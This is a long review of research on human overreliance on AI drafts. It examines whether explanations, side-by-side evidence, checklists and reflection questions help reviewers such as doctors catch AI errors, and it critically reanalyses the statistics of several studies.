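Besides linking a sentence to its source, software can support a draft by showing an explanation, meaning the reasons, evidence or feature weights behind an output. A feature weight scores how much one part of the input influenced the result. Many designers expect explanations to expose bad reasoning. If an AI system recommends fluids and rest because a child's symptoms are typical of a stomach virus, a doctor who reads that reason may remember that the parent also mentioned thirst. But the reason may also reassure her, because it sounds like something a competent colleague would write. Which effect is stronger seems to depend on how easily she can check what she is told.

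### Explanations that made people agree more

By 2021, several studies had reported that people made better decisions when an AI explained its advice. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) pointed out a flaw in this evidence: in almost all of these studies, the AI alone was more accurate than people with its help. In one experiment on fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, the AI alone 87.0%, and people with the AI 74.6%. Anything that makes people agree with such an AI more often will raise their accuracy, even if they learn nothing from the explanation.

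Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Some judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, and others answered logic questions from the LSAT, the law school admission test.

| Task | Questions per person | People alone (pilot test) | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
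| Beer reviews | 50 | 87% | 84% |
| Book reviews | 50 | 85% | 84% |
| LSAT questions | 20 | 67% | 65% |

About 100 people took part in each condition of each task. One group worked without AI, and another saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence as a percentage. The remaining groups saw these and one of three kinds of explanation:

- **One-sided:** support for the recommended answer only.
- **Two-sided:** support for the AI's top two answers. This is a contrastive explanation, because it lets the reader compare the recommendation with an alternative.
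- **Adaptive:** one-sided when the AI was confident, and two-sided when it was not.

For the reviews, the software highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI. Another group saw adaptive explanations made of phrases a researcher had picked by hand. The researchers wrote all the LSAT explanations themselves, in at most two sentences each, and argued for wrong answers in the same tone as for right ones. Of the three tasks, the LSAT task therefore had the explanations most like a fluent rationale from a language model.

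Participants learned after each question whether they had been right, and earned more for right answers. On the reviews, they earned an extra bonus for scoring above 90%, which they could not do by following the AI every time, so they had good reason to look for its mistakes.

People who saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence figure judged 89% of beer reviews correctly, compared with 82% for people without AI. They also did better than the AI alone, and the same happened in the other two tasks. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy in any task. For beer reviews, people who saw one-sided explanations scored 88%.

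For beer reviews, as for the LSAT questions, one-sided explanations raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. For book reviews, however, they improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes about books unaided, so they may have learned early to distrust it. Bansal and colleagues reported significance tests for overall accuracy but not for the separate results when the AI was right or wrong, so this pattern is less certain than the lack of an overall gain.

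Overall accuracy is a poor guide here because the AI was right on 42 of the 50 reviews. A one-percentage-point gain on those 42 offsets a loss of about five points on the other eight. In an office where 95% of drafts are sound, a one-point gain on sound drafts would offset a 19-point loss on faulty ones.

Explanations also had little to add to the confidence figure, because in each review task, seven of the AI's eight mistakes were among the 25 reviews on which it was least confident. Two-sided explanations made people agree with the AI less often on those 25, as intended. But the AI was right on the other 18, so people needed to work out which recommendations to reject, and doubting the AI in general did not help them do that.

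People still liked the better-written explanations. On beer reviews, 70% of those who saw adaptive explanations made from hand-picked phrases called the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence. The researchers also asked participants how they had used the AI. In the sample of answers they coded, about 330 came from people who had seen explanations. Of these, 138 mentioned using the explanations, but only 17 mentioned using them to check the AI's reasoning. Others used the highlights to skim the review. Someone who skims a draft this way reads mainly the passages that support the AI's conclusion.

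### Other explanation styles and expert users

Other explanation styles have not reliably done better. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) compared feature-based explanations, which mark the important parts of the input, with example-based ones, which show similar cases. The 274 participants did no better with either style, or with both, than with advice alone. They relied more on wrong advice when the explanations included examples, even though the examples seemed to make the AI's predictions easier to understand. People may understand how a system reaches its answers without being able to tell which answers are wrong.

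Casolin and colleagues cite a partly positive result from Schemmer and others, in which feature-based explanations raised relative AI reliance but did not significantly change relative self-reliance. Explanations with this effect are useful when a reviewer tends to reject good drafts, but they don't help her catch more errors.

Explanations may not help experts either. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of research with clinicians, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans under three conditions, one after another. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI and 87.7% with the AI's prediction. When the software also marked the parts of the image that had influenced the prediction, accuracy was 88.5%, not significantly higher than with the prediction alone. These averages combine cases where the AI was right with cases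 where it was wrong, so the explanations could have had opposite effects in the two, as they did on the LSAT questions.

### When checking is worth the effort

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) argues that people choose whether to check the AI's advice, and that most earlier explanations had not made checking any easier. To check an argument about an LSAT passage, people have to read the passage and think it through, just as they would to answer the question themselves. In the meal-planning experiment, checking the AI's list of ingredients took about as much effort as studying the photograph without it. If the paper is right, designers may have less reason to leave explanations out than they would if people accepted wrong advice only because explanations lulled them.

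In their cost-benefit model, a person who receives AI advice can accept it, do the task alone, or check the advice using whatever explanation she has. Accepting it takes no effort but risks error. She chooses the option that seems to give the best return for the effort, but the model doesn't assume she calculates this consciously.

An invented example puts numbers on the choice:

value of checking = chance of an error × chance that checking finds it × loss if the error gets through

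Suppose a draft has a 5% chance of containing an error, checking has a 60% chance of finding it, and an error that gets through creates 20 minutes of later work for the reviewer. Checking then saves her an average of 0.05 × 0.6 × 20 = 0.6 minutes, or 36 seconds, of later work. If the check takes three minutes, she saves time by skipping it. An explanation changes her decision only if it shortens the check to less than 36 seconds or increases the amount of later work the check saves.

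| Situation | Chance of error | Chance of finding it | Loss | Value of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5% | 60% | 20 minutes | 36 seconds |
| Explanation makes any error obvious | 5% | 100% | 20 minutes | 60 seconds |
| Explanation makes errors seem rarer | 2% (as she sees it) | 60% | 20 minutes | 14 seconds |
| Loss includes harm to other people | 5% | 60% | 300 minutes | 9 minutes |

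The third row shows how the model can explain the results on beer reviews and LSAT questions. A persuasive rationale may make a draft seem safer without making it quicker to check, so the reviewer has less reason to check it. In the last row, a three-minute check is well worth the time for the organisation and its patients, but not for the reviewer. A reviewer who skips it may be acting sensibly for herself, and a better explanation won't fully remove that conflict of interests.

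The calculation also leaves out factors that matter in real work, such as professional pride, fear of blame and how interesting the case is. It treats checking as all or nothing, although a reviewer can spend ten seconds on the one sentence that worries her.

### Five experiments with mazes

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the model with mazes because they could vary the difficulty of the task and of the explanation separately. Online participants had to work out which of four exits could be reached from the start, and a simulated AI suggested one. In most of the experiments, the AI was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% people scored alone in pilot tests. The mazes measured 10 by 10, 25 by 25 or 50 by 50 squares. In the main explanation condition, the software highlighted the AI's path from the start to the suggested exit. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, that path went through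 a wall.

| Experiment | Participants | What the researchers varied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 340 | Maze size, and whether people saw the path | The path reduced overreliance in hard mazes, with no clear effect in easy or medium ones |
| 2 | 340, half of them from experiment 1 | Highlighted path or directions in words | Less overreliance with the highlighted path in medium and hard mazes |
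| 3 | 286, of whom 31 were new | How visible the AI's mistake was | Least overreliance when the mistake was most visible |
| 4 | 114 | Bonus of 1 cent or 50 cents per right answer, and whether people saw the path | Less overreliance with the larger bonus, and with the path |
| 5 | 76 | Maze size and type of explanation | People gave up more pay for explanations that saved more effort |

In the first experiment, people without an explanation overrelied on the AI more in medium mazes than in easy ones. This fits the model, because a bigger maze takes longer to check. In the hardest mazes, the highlighted path reduced overreliance, and an exploratory analysis found that it also raised accuracy. A person could follow the path and check whether it crossed a wall instead of searching 2,500 squares.

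The evidence that explanations make no difference in easy mazes is weaker. The estimated reduction, on the statistical model's scale and not in percentage points, was 1.74 in hard mazes (95% credible interval 0.89 to 2.76) and 0.16 in easy mazes (−1.68 to 2.17). The interval for easy mazes includes the estimate for hard mazes, so the data show that the path helped in hard mazes, but not that it helped more there than in easy ones.

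In the second experiment, some participants read the AI's path as a list such as "left, up, right". The list contained the same information as the highlighted path, but they had to trace each step on the maze themselves. They overrelied on the AI more than people who saw the highlighted path, and about as much as people who got no explanation. The researchers compared them with participants from the first experiment and did not randomise everyone at once, so differences between the two samples could have contributed. Still, the result is a reason to avoid describing in a paragraph what the reviewer could see at a glance.

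In the third experiment, 16 people saw a partial explanation, a highlighted path that stopped where it hit a wall. They overrelied less than people with no explanation, but not detectably less than those who saw the complete path. For another 15 people, the path turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of them accepted a wrong suggestion. The described procedure implies that each of them saw three wrong suggestions, or 45 in total. Zero acceptances out of 45 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%, or higher if each person tends to respond the same way each time. The blue line also required software that could detect where the AI had gone wrong, and an organisation with such software could correct the draft before anyone reviewed it.

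The fourth experiment, which varied the bonus for each right answer, provides the best evidence that people decide whether to check. When the bonus rose from 1 cent to 50 cents, people overrelied less, even though the money added no information about the maze. Some of those who accepted wrong suggestions for 1 cent could therefore have caught them. Habit could also explain the results with highlighted paths, because a coloured line through a wall might catch the eye of someone who had no intention of checking. On the model's scale, the estimated effect of the highlighted path (2.47) was larger than that of the bonus (0.93).

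In the last experiment, people chose between earning 100 credits for a maze with only the AI's suggestion and earning fewer credits for a maze that also came with an explanation. The software adjusted the smaller reward after each choice until the two options seemed about equally attractive. People gave up about 19 more credits for the highlighted path than for the list of directions, and about 17 more for the path in medium mazes than in easy ones. These sums were very small, since 100 credits in medium mazes were worth only 10 cents.

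Unlike a written draft, each maze has a single right exit, and a suggested path that goes through a wall must be wrong. The researchers note that they did not test open-ended writing, high-stakes decisions or the imperfect explanations that real systems produce. The experiments support the idea that easier checking reduces overreliance, but they don't measure how much an explanation would help with a letter or a report.

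### Whether the explanation lets the reviewer verify the answer

The maze and LSAT results are compatible if the value of an explanation depends on whether people can use it to verify the answer. The highlighted path in the maze let them do that. Highlighted words in a beer review showed what had influenced the AI, but readers still had to read to the end to rule out a negative ending. The LSAT arguments made the recommended answer sound reasonable, and people had to solve the problem themselves to find the flaw in an argument.

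Explanations for written drafts also differ in whether they help the reviewer check the draft. A drafted reply may give a dose with the calculation beside it: weight 18 kg, 15 mg per kg, dose 270 mg. A doctor can compare the weight with the record and do the multiplication in seconds. A statement that the dose is "appropriate for the child's age and weight" would not help her check it. A date beside vaccination guidance would help her notice that the guidance might be out of date, but a paragraph on why vaccination matters would not.

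An explanation that a reviewer can check can be useful even if it does not describe how the AI reached its answer. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) note in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* that a language model's explanation may not reflect what produced its answer. This is a serious problem for anyone studying the model's reasoning, but a dose calculation that agrees with the patient's record is useful to a doctor even if the model wrote the dose before the calculation.

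Length also affects whether anyone will check. In the study by Spitzer and colleagues, the step-by-step explanations from language models averaged about 189 words, while the case descriptions averaged 55. At that length, explanations for a letter with 20 claims would total almost 3,800 words. A reviewer reading 250 words a minute would need about 15 minutes to read them, far longer than the letter itself would take.

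### Three formats for radiologists

Spitzer and colleagues give the strongest recent argument for showing a model's reasoning. They asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 patients from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. The other three received uncorrected output, including mistakes, from GPT-4, a language model that can also interpret images. One of these groups saw a brief answer with little or no explanation, another saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short comment on each (a differential diagnosis), and the third saw a step-by-step rationale for a single diagnosis.

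Radiologists given the step-by-step rationale were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2), and 7.2 points more often than those given the brief answer (0.3 to 14.2). Neither the brief answer nor the list significantly improved accuracy over working without AI. The researchers conclude that the reasoning helped physicians recognise and correct the model's errors.

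The figures for how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the model only partly support that conclusion.

| GPT-4's output | Brief answer | Ranked list | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis, right explanation | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Right diagnosis, wrong explanation | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Wrong diagnosis, right explanation | 25.0% | 63.3% | no such cases |
| Wrong diagnosis, wrong explanation | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

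When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the model equally often with the brief answer and with the step-by-step rationale. The rationale therefore prevented overreliance better than the list did, but no better than the brief answer, which explained almost nothing. Radiologists also followed correct diagnoses at least as often when the rationale contained mistakes (94.0%) as when it did not (90.8%). If they had used the rationale to judge the diagnosis, its mistakes should have put some of them off, although many may have known the answer already.

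Part of the gain came from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when asked to reason step by step, compared with 15 for the brief answer and 13 for the first diagnosis on the list. One extra right answer in 20 is five percentage points, which could account for much of the 7.2-point gain over the brief answer. The rationale's advantage remained in an analysis that adjusted for whether the model's output was right. It disappeared when the researchers looked only at cases in which every format had been right or every format had been wrong, though that left fewer cases in which the AI's help could matter. The model alone also outperformed every group of radiologists, so agreeing with it more often would have raised their accuracy, as in the older studies that Bansal and colleagues criticised.

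The poor results for the ranked list are surprising, because doctors use differential diagnoses to avoid settling on one answer too soon. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete and discourages people from thinking of a sixth. In their published example, the patient had a melanoma that began in the eye. The list put metastatic carcinoma first, followed by four other conditions with reasons why each was less likely, and melanoma was not on it. The two-sided explanations in the review and LSAT tasks gave support for the alternative, whereas this list's comments on the alternatives were further arguments for the model's first choice. However, the layout may not explain the whole difference, because the formats produced different mistakes and the list's mistakes may have been more plausible.

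Based on this evidence, a designer could reasonably prefer a step-by-step rationale to a ranked list, and use it to get better output from an older model. But the experiment does not show that reading the rationale helps a reviewer catch errors. Its participants also wrote only a diagnosis, so none had to find a wrong sentence in a long report.

### Showing evidence beside the AI's answer

Software can show reviewers documents to check, either with the model's account of them or without it. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) studied both approaches with 208 people, who each assessed eight claims from fact-checking websites. For each claim, participants saw an AI system's verdict (true or false) and its certainty as a percentage. They could open two evidence documents on the same screen, then chose either to use the verdict or to do more research. Half the verdicts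 were wrong.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to see no further explanation, reasons for the verdict, or reasons for the AI's level of certainty, such as a conflict between the two documents.

| | No explanation | Reasons for the verdict | Reasons for the certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used right verdicts | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| Used wrong verdicts | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |
| Opened all the evidence | 83% | 57% | 55% |

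The explanations did not significantly change how often people used right or wrong verdicts. Sensitivity (d′) was about 1.0 in all three groups, so people did not get noticeably better or worse at telling right verdicts from wrong ones.

The explanations reduced how much evidence people opened, as the diagram of arguments did in the medical-questions experiment. Participants in the fact-checking study made equally good decisions with less evidence, so an explanation may have saved them reading. But a reviewer who reads only the AI's summary of a document can't notice what the summary leaves out. A model that misreads a patient's message when writing a draft may also misread it when explaining the draft.

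Some people who did compare an explanation with the documents found it useful. One participant wrote, "Sometimes by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic." Noticing a visible contradiction between an explanation and its source is the kind of easy check favoured under the cost-benefit model.

People said they had used the evidence in 67.8% of their decisions, more than any other source of information. But every group could open the evidence, so this figure does not prove that it reduced overreliance. The study also differed from office work in ways that encouraged checking. In early trials, people had read the documents and ignored the AI, so the researchers stopped asking whether the claim was true and instead asked whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research. Participants lost nothing by choosing more research, and half the verdicts were wrong. Even so, they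 used more than a third of the wrong verdicts.

Research on language models' answers to questions gives more direct support for showing sources. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that sources made people rely less on wrong answers and more on right ones. People also took inconsistencies within an explanation as a sign that the answer might be unreliable. Broken links and junk sources would presumably not help, according to the paper.

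How people benefit from sources is less clear. Warren and colleagues note that in earlier question-answering research, people clicked at least one linked source only 22% to 28% of the time. They also note that the researchers in that earlier work had chosen the linked pages for accuracy. A reputable name under the answer may have influenced people more than the contents of the page.

In the fact-checking study, by contrast, 64% of people opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. The documents were one click away on the same screen, which probably explains part of the difference. People also had only two documents per claim, and checking the AI was their only task. A reviewer with 50 letters to approve will need evidence that is at least as easy to reach, with the relevant lines already in view.

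Evidence can also mislead. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, and some participants judged documents by whether they contained statistics. A reviewer needs to see who wrote a source and when, because a precise figure from an unreliable page can look more trustworthy than it is.

### Choosing what to show

For each type of claim in a draft, a designer can ask whether the explanation would help a reviewer find an error faster.

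1. If she could, show the explanation in its most compact form beside the claim. Suitable forms include the line of the patient's record that gives the dose, a calculation with its inputs, and the name and date of a guideline. In code, the result of running a test on an unusual input would serve the same purpose.
2. If the explanation only gives reasons to believe the claim, leave it off the approval screen. This includes most paragraphs in which a language model justifies its own draft. The software can keep them behind a button for reviewers who don't understand a recommendation, or who often reject good ones.
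3. If the claim is easy to check unaided, show nothing extra. A doctor doesn't need a paragraph on why the draft greets the patient by the right name.

An organisation might still choose to show reviewers a persuasive rationale when the AI is much more accurate than they are and a missed error does little harm, because agreeing with the AI more often would then improve the average result. A product catalogue might meet both conditions, but in a clinic the errors reviewers miss could be the dangerous ones.

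For an important judgement, a contrastive explanation may be better than a one-sided rationale if it gives real support for the alternative. For example, the software could show "this is probably a stomach virus" alongside the parts of the parent's message that fit a more dangerous condition. This might help reviewers notice omissions, which explanations of the draft's own sentences can't reveal. No experiment described here has tested contrastive explanations on long drafts, and two-sided explanations did not improve accuracy in Bansal and colleagues' study. The software would also have to identify the right alternative, which GPT-4 failed to do in the melanoma case.

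Whether to show the explanation should therefore be tested on drafts with planted errors. An evaluator can compare how many errors reviewers catch with the draft alone, the draft plus a rationale, and the draft plus evidence beside each claim. The AI system that will be in use should write the rationales for the faulty drafts too, because an unconvincing rationale written by hand would make the risk of persuading reviewers to accept errors look smaller than it is. The evaluator should also record how long each review takes and how often reviewers open the evidence. If reviewers rarely open the evidence and catch no more errors with it than with the draft alone, the next version should show the relevant line without a click.

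## Asking reviewers to question a draft before accepting it

A reviewer can ignore an explanation or a highlight more easily than a question she must answer before the accept button works, though she can still answer carelessly. The question also gives her a task on the draft itself, unlike a requirement to write her own answer before seeing the AI's.

Suppose a parent writes that a child is vomiting and constantly thirsty, and the AI draft blames a stomach virus and recommends fluids and rest. A designer could set the doctor several different tasks:

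| Task | Question about the draft | What a careful answer would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Name an assumption | What does this advice take for granted? | That the cause is a virus |
| Imagine a failure | What happens to the child if this advice is wrong? | That waiting at home could be dangerous |
| Consider an alternative | Which dangerous illness could cause these symptoms? | Ketoacidosis |
| Compare with the source | Which symptoms in the parent's message would a stomach virus not explain? | The constant thirst |
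| Complete a checklist | Does the draft tell the parent when to seek emergency care? | That the warning is missing |

A bad question for the same draft would be "Have you checked that this reply is accurate and complete?" A doctor who thinks the draft looks fine will click "yes" without reopening the parent's message. The question about unexplained symptoms is better because she has to reread the message to answer it honestly, though she could still type "none" without doing so.

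"Could this be ketoacidosis?" would be more direct still. But the software could ask that only if it already suspected the error.

### An experiment with long drafts

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) ran one of the few experiments in which people reviewed long AI drafts. They recruited 214 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and gave each five writing tasks. For each task, participants saw the source material, along with a plan of four or six steps and a finished draft, both written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. In three of the tasks, the researchers had told GPT-4o to put an error in the plan, which carried over into the draft.

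| Task | Words in source | Words in draft | Seeded error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library notice (warm-up) | 22 | 45 | None |
| Report on reviews of an app | 971 | 521 | Emphasises praise, although many reviews were negative |
| Essay on importing medicines | 944 | 651 | None |
| Summary of a council meeting | 592 | 510 | Leaves out the follow-up actions |
| News summary for a museum | 465 | 118 | Adds familiar background to the new findings |

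Participants rated how close the draft was to being ready, completed the step for their group, rated the draft again and wrote feedback on it. The researchers counted an error as found if the feedback identified it, so participants didn't have to correct anything. The four groups had different steps:

- **Control (60 people):** They clicked a button to proceed.
- **Assumptions (45 people):** They chose at least one step of the plan and selected the assumptions behind it from two options, or typed their own.
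- **What-if (50 people):** They chose the most critical step and described what would happen if it failed or changed.
- **Both (59 people):** They answered the assumptions question and then the what-if question.

In their abstract, Ghosh and colleagues report that the assumptions question reduced overreliance most effectively. The assumptions group had the lowest overreliance and the what-if group the highest, and this was the only significant difference in overreliance after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.008). No group differed significantly from the control group, so the assumptions question could have reduced overreliance, the what-if question could have increased it, or both could have had a small effect. Based on the published effect size, the gap between the two groups was at most about 19 percentage points.

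Even this difference is less certain than the p-value suggests, because the test treated each person's three answers as independent. If each person's results have a correlation of 0.2, as in the earlier sample-size example, the corrected p-value is about 0.04. Dropout was also uneven. The researchers assigned people to the groups in rotation, yet 60 finished in the control group and only 45 in the assumptions group. If the least patient people left, those who remained may have been more careful than average. But 59 finished in the group with both questions, so the assumptions question itself may not have driven people away.

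The questions did not significantly change how often people rejected sound drafts. But the experiment had only two sound drafts, one of them the 45-word warm-up, so a moderate increase could have gone unnoticed.

### The conflict between the two analyses

A second analysis seems to contradict the first. Ghosh and colleagues modeled accuracy on all five tasks, adjusting for the task and for participants' traits. The assumptions group had an odds ratio of 0.45 for accurate feedback compared with the control group (95% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.75). Taken literally, this result means the question more than halved people's odds of judging a draft correctly.

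| Group | Rank by unadjusted accuracy | Accuracy in the model | Accuracy if the model's outcome is reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | 1 (best) | 33% | 67% |
| Both | 2 | 42% | 58% |
| Control | 3 | 52% | 48% |
| What-if | 4 | 58% | 42% |

The model ranks the groups in exactly the opposite order from the unadjusted data. Adjusting for the task can't explain this, because everyone did the same five tasks. The results for individual tasks are reversed too. In the unadjusted data, people were less accurate on the drafts with errors, but in the model they were more accurate on them. In an appendix, the researchers also interpret the assumptions group's low figure as a lower chance of judging a draft *incorrectly*.

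The most likely explanation is that the statistical model counted wrong judgements as successes. In that case, 0.45 would be the odds ratio for being wrong, and the assumptions group would have done better than the control group. But the published definition counts right judgements, and the main text describes the result as lower accuracy, so only the data or a correction from the researchers could resolve this.

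The p-values don't help interpret the difference between the assumptions and control groups because they seem inconsistent. The model gives p = 0.002, but the researchers report p = 0.33 after a Tukey correction for comparing four groups, which should have raised the value only to about 0.01.

People in the experiment overrelied less with the assumptions question than with the what-if question, so an organisation choosing between the two has some reason to prefer the assumptions question. The experiment doesn't establish that either question is better than an ordinary screen with no question.

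### What participants preferred

Participants' opinions were a poor guide to which question worked. According to the abstract, they found the what-if question more helpful, although the assumptions question was more effective. In the detailed results, however, helpfulness ratings did not differ significantly between the two groups that answered only one of these questions. The group that answered both gave significantly higher ratings than either.

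People who answered both questions did not differ significantly in overreliance from any other group, and they found the questions more mentally demanding than people who answered only the assumptions question did. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that a second question may spread people's attention too thinly.

The researchers also interviewed 12 other people who had tried the control screen and each question separately. Six liked the assumptions question most, four preferred the what-if question and one preferred no question. So the interviews don't support the claim that people favoured the what-if question either.

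People in the assumptions group changed their rating of a draft's readiness significantly more often than the control group, but the difference was no longer significant after adjustment for participants' traits and the task. A changed rating is weak evidence of a good review, since a person may become more confident in a faulty draft.

### Why a general question may miss the error

The report on app reviews suggests one reason why the assumptions question did better. The faulty step in its plan told the AI to emphasise commonly cited positives. These are the two questions that participants could answer about it:

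| | What-if question | Assumptions question on the faulty step |
|---|---|---|
| What people had to do | Choose the most critical step and describe what happens if it "fails or changes" | Select the assumptions behind emphasising the positives |
| Options offered | The six steps of the plan | That keeping up the team's confidence matters most, or that a balanced view is more persuasive |
| Attention drawn to the missing criticism | Only if the person chooses this step and thinks of it | Yes, by the option about balance |

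The what-if question was badly suited to catching the error, because participants had to choose from the steps in the plan and the missing step was not among them. Someone could choose the step about sorting reviews into themes and write a sensible answer without noticing that the draft was one-sided. The assumptions question came close to pointing out the error. In the council task, one of its options was that action items, which the draft had left out, were "not the focus of executive awareness".

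Not everyone saw these hints, because participants were required to open the question on only one step. They opened several questions on average, but someone who opened two of the six at random would have had a one-in-three chance of seeing the useful one.

Ghosh and colleagues think the groups differed because examining assumptions suits the review of a plan better than working through hypothetical outcomes. But the assumptions questions were also more specific to each plan, and people could answer them by selecting an option instead of writing. A fairer comparison would include a general assumptions question ("What does this draft assume?") and a specific what-if question ("What would the design team miss if it read only the praise?"). If both specific questions work better than both general ones, specificity matters more than the type of reasoning.

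Both questions may help by prompting reviewers to return to the source and the plan, as the 12 interviewees often did. Before answering, most of them had looked at the source only after seeing the AI's work, and some had barely looked at the plan. One participant had skimmed the app report without knowing how to begin checking it. When asked about assumptions, the participant noticed that the AI seemed to rely on information that was not in the source.

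An interface can also prompt reflection without posing a question. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, built one that shows writers how much of the AI's text they have reused. Four people tried it, and it seemed to make them more aware of their borrowing. The display is less useful for approving drafts, because a reviewer should reuse nearly all of a good draft, and a high figure doesn't show which sentence is wrong.

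### Three steps for checking short replies

Even a step that leads people to the source may not offset the harm from a bad AI suggestion. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2025) asked 34 employees of a multinational company to answer eight questions about topics such as leave and travel. Each question came with a reference document, averaging about 555 words, and a short AI reply that participants could edit. Four of the replies were sound, and the other four contained hallucinations, which are plausible statements that the source does not support.

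The researchers randomly assigned each person one of three steps, which appeared in half of the tasks:

- **Read first:** The person saw the reference document before the rest of the task.
- **Highlight:** The software coloured passages in the document that were similar in meaning to the AI's reply.
- **Formulate:** The person wrote a reply before seeing the AI's.

The researchers scored the final replies on six yes-or-no criteria covering faithfulness to the document, accuracy and completeness. The average was 5.77 when the AI's reply was sound and 4.34 when it contained a hallucination. No step significantly reduced this gap. Part of the gap may be due to differences in difficulty, because the sound and faulty AI replies answered different questions.

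Participants also rarely relied on wrong replies, so the steps had little overreliance to prevent. They used text from only 13% of the hallucinated replies, compared with 92% of the sound ones. The instructions had warned them that the AI might be wrong and told them to check its replies against the document, which was on the same screen. With so few people and so little overreliance, the experiment could easily have missed a useful effect.

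The formulate step may have made people rely more on the AI in tasks where the step was switched off. In those tasks, people in the formulate group used the AI's text 61% of the time, compared with 42% in the highlight group. Ashktorab and colleagues sometimes describe this difference as significant, but its p-value was 0.09. They suggest that people who had found the step tiring saved effort once it was gone. The extra use was not necessarily harmful, because half the AI's replies were sound and there was no significant evidence that the extra use was concentrated on the wrong ones.

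Some participants gave the correct information but kept the AI's false statement next to it. In a reply about booking hotels for personal trips, one participant kept the AI's sentence that employees could use the corporate credit card, then added that they should book with a personal card. Another participant, who was in the formulate group, first wrote that the information was not available, then replaced this with a confident but wrong reply based on the AI's answer.

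One participant complained that the highlights almost never marked the part of the document that contained the answer. This may be because the software searched for passages that resembled the AI's reply, not passages that answered the employee's question. If the reply is wrong, the most similar passage may make it look right. A comparison with the source should therefore start from the original question.

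### A checklist for doctors

A checklist can ask several questions at once, but doctors may complete it without thinking any harder. *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias* (O'Sullivan and Schofield, 2019) reports a randomized trial of one such checklist, without AI. Doctors and medical students answered questions online about ten short cases, each designed to provoke a common reasoning error. After each case, one group also had to complete a checklist called SLOW before continuing. Its letters prompted them to ask whether they were sure, look again for missing information and links, consider the opposite, and think of the worst-case scenario.

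The checklist group got 2.8 of the ten cases right on average, and the control group 3.1 (p = 0.49). The researchers analysed only 76 of the 300 people they recruited, far short of the 168 they had planned. Most of the others quit after one or two questions, so the people who finished may have been unusually persistent.

Although the sample was small, the 95% confidence interval for the difference excludes the gain the researchers had hoped for, which was ten percentage points, or one case in ten. The interval runs from 0.94 cases fewer to 0.45 cases more, so a smaller benefit remains possible.

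The checklist did not significantly slow people down. The group that used it took about 24.5 minutes in total, and the control group took about 22.7. O'Sullivan and Schofield suspect that some people just clicked through the boxes.

The researchers also asked 20 other doctors and students to think aloud while working on the cases, and gave the checklist to 15 of them. These 15 liked it, and some added precautions to their plans after considering the opposite, even when their diagnosis did not improve. Such precautions could matter in a drafted reply to a parent, who needs to know when to seek emergency care even if a virus remains the most likely cause. But the interviews were not a randomized comparison, and explaining a decision aloud may itself make people reason more carefully.

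People in both parts of the study were checking their own reasoning, as doctors do in a diagnostic time-out, so the results may not apply to checking a draft by someone else.

### Questions written by an AI

Fixed checklists can't refer to the details of each draft. A language model can write new questions for each one, but the evidence for this is weak. *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) compared six designs with 108 people, 18 for each design. Participants made 20 decisions about meals for people with diabetes. They made each decision alone, then with an AI suggestion, then with extra support such as a written explanation, the AI's confidence or AI-written questions about its suggestion.

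Across all the designs, people started with the right answer in 203 cases where the AI was wrong, and in 94 of these they switched to a wrong one. Good questions could have prevented such switches, but the AI-written questions did not significantly improve accuracy (p = 0.302). People also rated the questions lower than written explanations for ease and usefulness (3.9 compared with 5.4).

The design may have understated the benefit of the questions, because participants had already answered twice and may have been unwilling to change their minds again. A group of 18 is also too small to rule out a useful effect. It is unclear whether the questions reduced trust. Chen and colleagues report in the text that they did so significantly, but their results table lists that drop under a display of past performance and shows no significant change for the questions.

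AI-written questions may also miss errors that come from gaps in the drafting model's knowledge. A model trained on outdated vaccination guidance, for example, is unlikely to generate a question about whether the guidance has changed. It might instead generate one about whether the reply mentions side effects, and a doctor who confirms that it does may become more confident in a draft that is still wrong.

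None of these experiments tests this directly. In the writing experiment, GPT-4o wrote both the faulty plans and the answer options for the assumptions questions. But it had made the errors on instruction, so, like the rating models in the traffic-light trial, it may have detected them more easily than errors it makes without being told to. One option about the app reviews mentioned a 300-word limit that the task did not set, though this option may have been deliberately wrong.

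Suppose, for illustration, that reviewers catch 70% of the errors that a question points to and 30% of the others. If AI-written questions point to 80% of the errors seeded for a test, reviewers catch 62% of them (0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30%). If the questions point to only 20% of the errors the model makes by itself, they catch 38% of those. A test that used only seeded errors would greatly exaggerate the benefit.

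An evaluator could collect real errors from past drafts and compare how well they are exposed by questions from the model that wrote the drafts, a different model and people who know the work. A different model might have learned newer guidance, but the two models could also share a common misconception.

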